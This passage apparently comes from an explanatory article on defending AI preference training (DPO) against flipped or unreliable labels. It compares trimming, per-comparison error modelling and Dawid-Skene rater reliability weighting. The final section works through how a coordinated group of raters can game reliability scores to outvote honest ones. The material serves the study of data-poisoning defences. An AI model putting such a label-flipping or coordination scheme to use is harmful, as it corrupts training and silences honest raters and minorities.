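The penalty discourages the weights from moving far from their starting point. Trim-K did very well against the largest-impact attack, but that attack flips exactly the comparisons that Trim-K discards. Against the targeted attack, Trim-K did worse than no defence because it discarded only 42% of the flipped comparisons. Most of the improvement against the targeted attack came from the penalty, and an older method designed for changes in the population of raters did slightly better still, at 0.103.

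The method in the last row assumes that every label has the same independent chance of being wrong. It was the best method when this was true and the worst against the targeted attack.

Defences can also make results worse. In smaller tests on three datasets, when a targeted attack flipped 5% of labels, DPO without a defence stayed closer to the clean result than any method with a penalty. When the attack flipped 20% or 30%, the penalty helped on all three datasets. K is also hard to choose. With 20% of labels flipped, Yang and colleagues chose the K that brought the result closest to a model trained on clean data, which a real combiner would not have. Even this K covered all the flips in only 15 of 36 cases.

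All the flips in these experiments were synthetic. The datasets contain real human choices, but the study treats the original labels as correct, so it doesn't show how trimming affects sincere disagreement.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate chance of error, ε, for each comparison, instead of assuming that every label is equally likely to be wrong. They base the estimate on the length of the answers, how predictable the text is, and how clearly the model being trained prefers one answer. If p is the probability that a rater would truly choose the recorded answer, the chance of seeing that label is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and training maximises this chance. At ε = 0.5 the comparison has no effect, and above that the method treats the label as reversed. If the estimates of ε are accurate, the result is comparable to training on clean data.

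This approach also gives less weight to people who disagree with the model's predictions. With ε = 0.1, a label to which the model assigns a 90% probability loses 12% of its usual influence, while one to which it assigns 10% loses 56%. The rater who gave the second label may be mistaken, but may also belong to a minority.

### Weighting raters by reliability

If several people judge each comparison and the data identifies them, the combiner can estimate how reliable each one is. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to do this in 1979. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the same approach to AI training. They assume that each comparison has a hidden true label, which is "A is better", "B is better" or "tie", and estimate it in a loop:

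1. Start with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote.
2. For each rater, estimate how often they give each label when the true label is A, B or a tie.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

A rater's reliability score is the average of their rates of giving the correct label. The procedure always converges, but possibly to a solution that isn't the best one.

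Huang and colleagues then discard the comparisons labelled as ties and give more weight to those on which reliable raters agree. Suppose one rater with a score of 0.8 chooses A and two raters with scores of 0.6 choose B. A then has 0.4 of the total score and B has 0.6. Because this split is nearly even, the comparison gets a weight of 0.51, while a unanimous comparison gets 0.88.

The method has been tested on real disagreement between raters, whereas Yang and colleagues introduced faults themselves. One dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 identified people. The other has 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters, so each position in its list of scores stood in for a rater. MultiPref gives the better evidence because one position in HelpSteer2 may combine many people's scores.

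Huang and colleagues trained two AI models on each dataset using three methods, including DPO, with and without reliability weighting. They compared the results on three measures of how often the trained model's answers beat those of another model. Weighting improved 32 of the 36 results, and 15 of those improvements were statistically significant. The other four results fell by at most 1.1 percentage points. For DPO with the Llama model on MultiPref, weighting raised the win rate on a set of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%. Most of that gain came from the new labels. The win rate was 45.4% with the new labels alone and 42.5% with only the extra weight for agreement, which was lower than with plain DPO.

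A rater with a low score isn't necessarily careless. The lowest scores in MultiPref mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few comparisons, so those scores were based on little evidence.

### When agreement is misleading

Reliability scores measure agreement with an estimate built from the raters' own choices, so a coordinated group can make itself look reliable. Suppose seven raters choose between two answers. Four are honest and independently pick the better answer 70% of the time. The other three all pick the same answer, chosen at random.

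The majority vote matches the three coordinated raters unless all four honest raters oppose them, so it agrees with them on 88% of comparisons but with each honest rater on only 62%. In the next round, three votes with a reliability of 0.88 outweigh four with a reliability of 0.62, even when the honest raters are unanimous. The estimated truth is then always the coordinated group's choice, which gives its members reliability scores of 1 and the honest raters scores of 0.5. Majority voting picks the better answer 62% of the time, but reliability weighting does so only 50% of the time.

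If 30 of 100 people consistently prefer kinder answers and the rest prefer more honest ones, the estimated truth follows the 70, and the 30 look unreliable however carefully they choose. If the 30 disagree with the majority on more than half of the comparisons, a two-answer version of the method counts their votes for one answer as evidence for the other. Judging reliability by whether people agree with their own earlier answers avoids this mistake.

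Discarding ties can also remove a minority's influence. On MultiPref, reliability estimation raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%. Huang and colleagues regard the additional ties as ambiguous comparisons that would add noise to training. Some may instead reflect sincere disagreement between people with different values.
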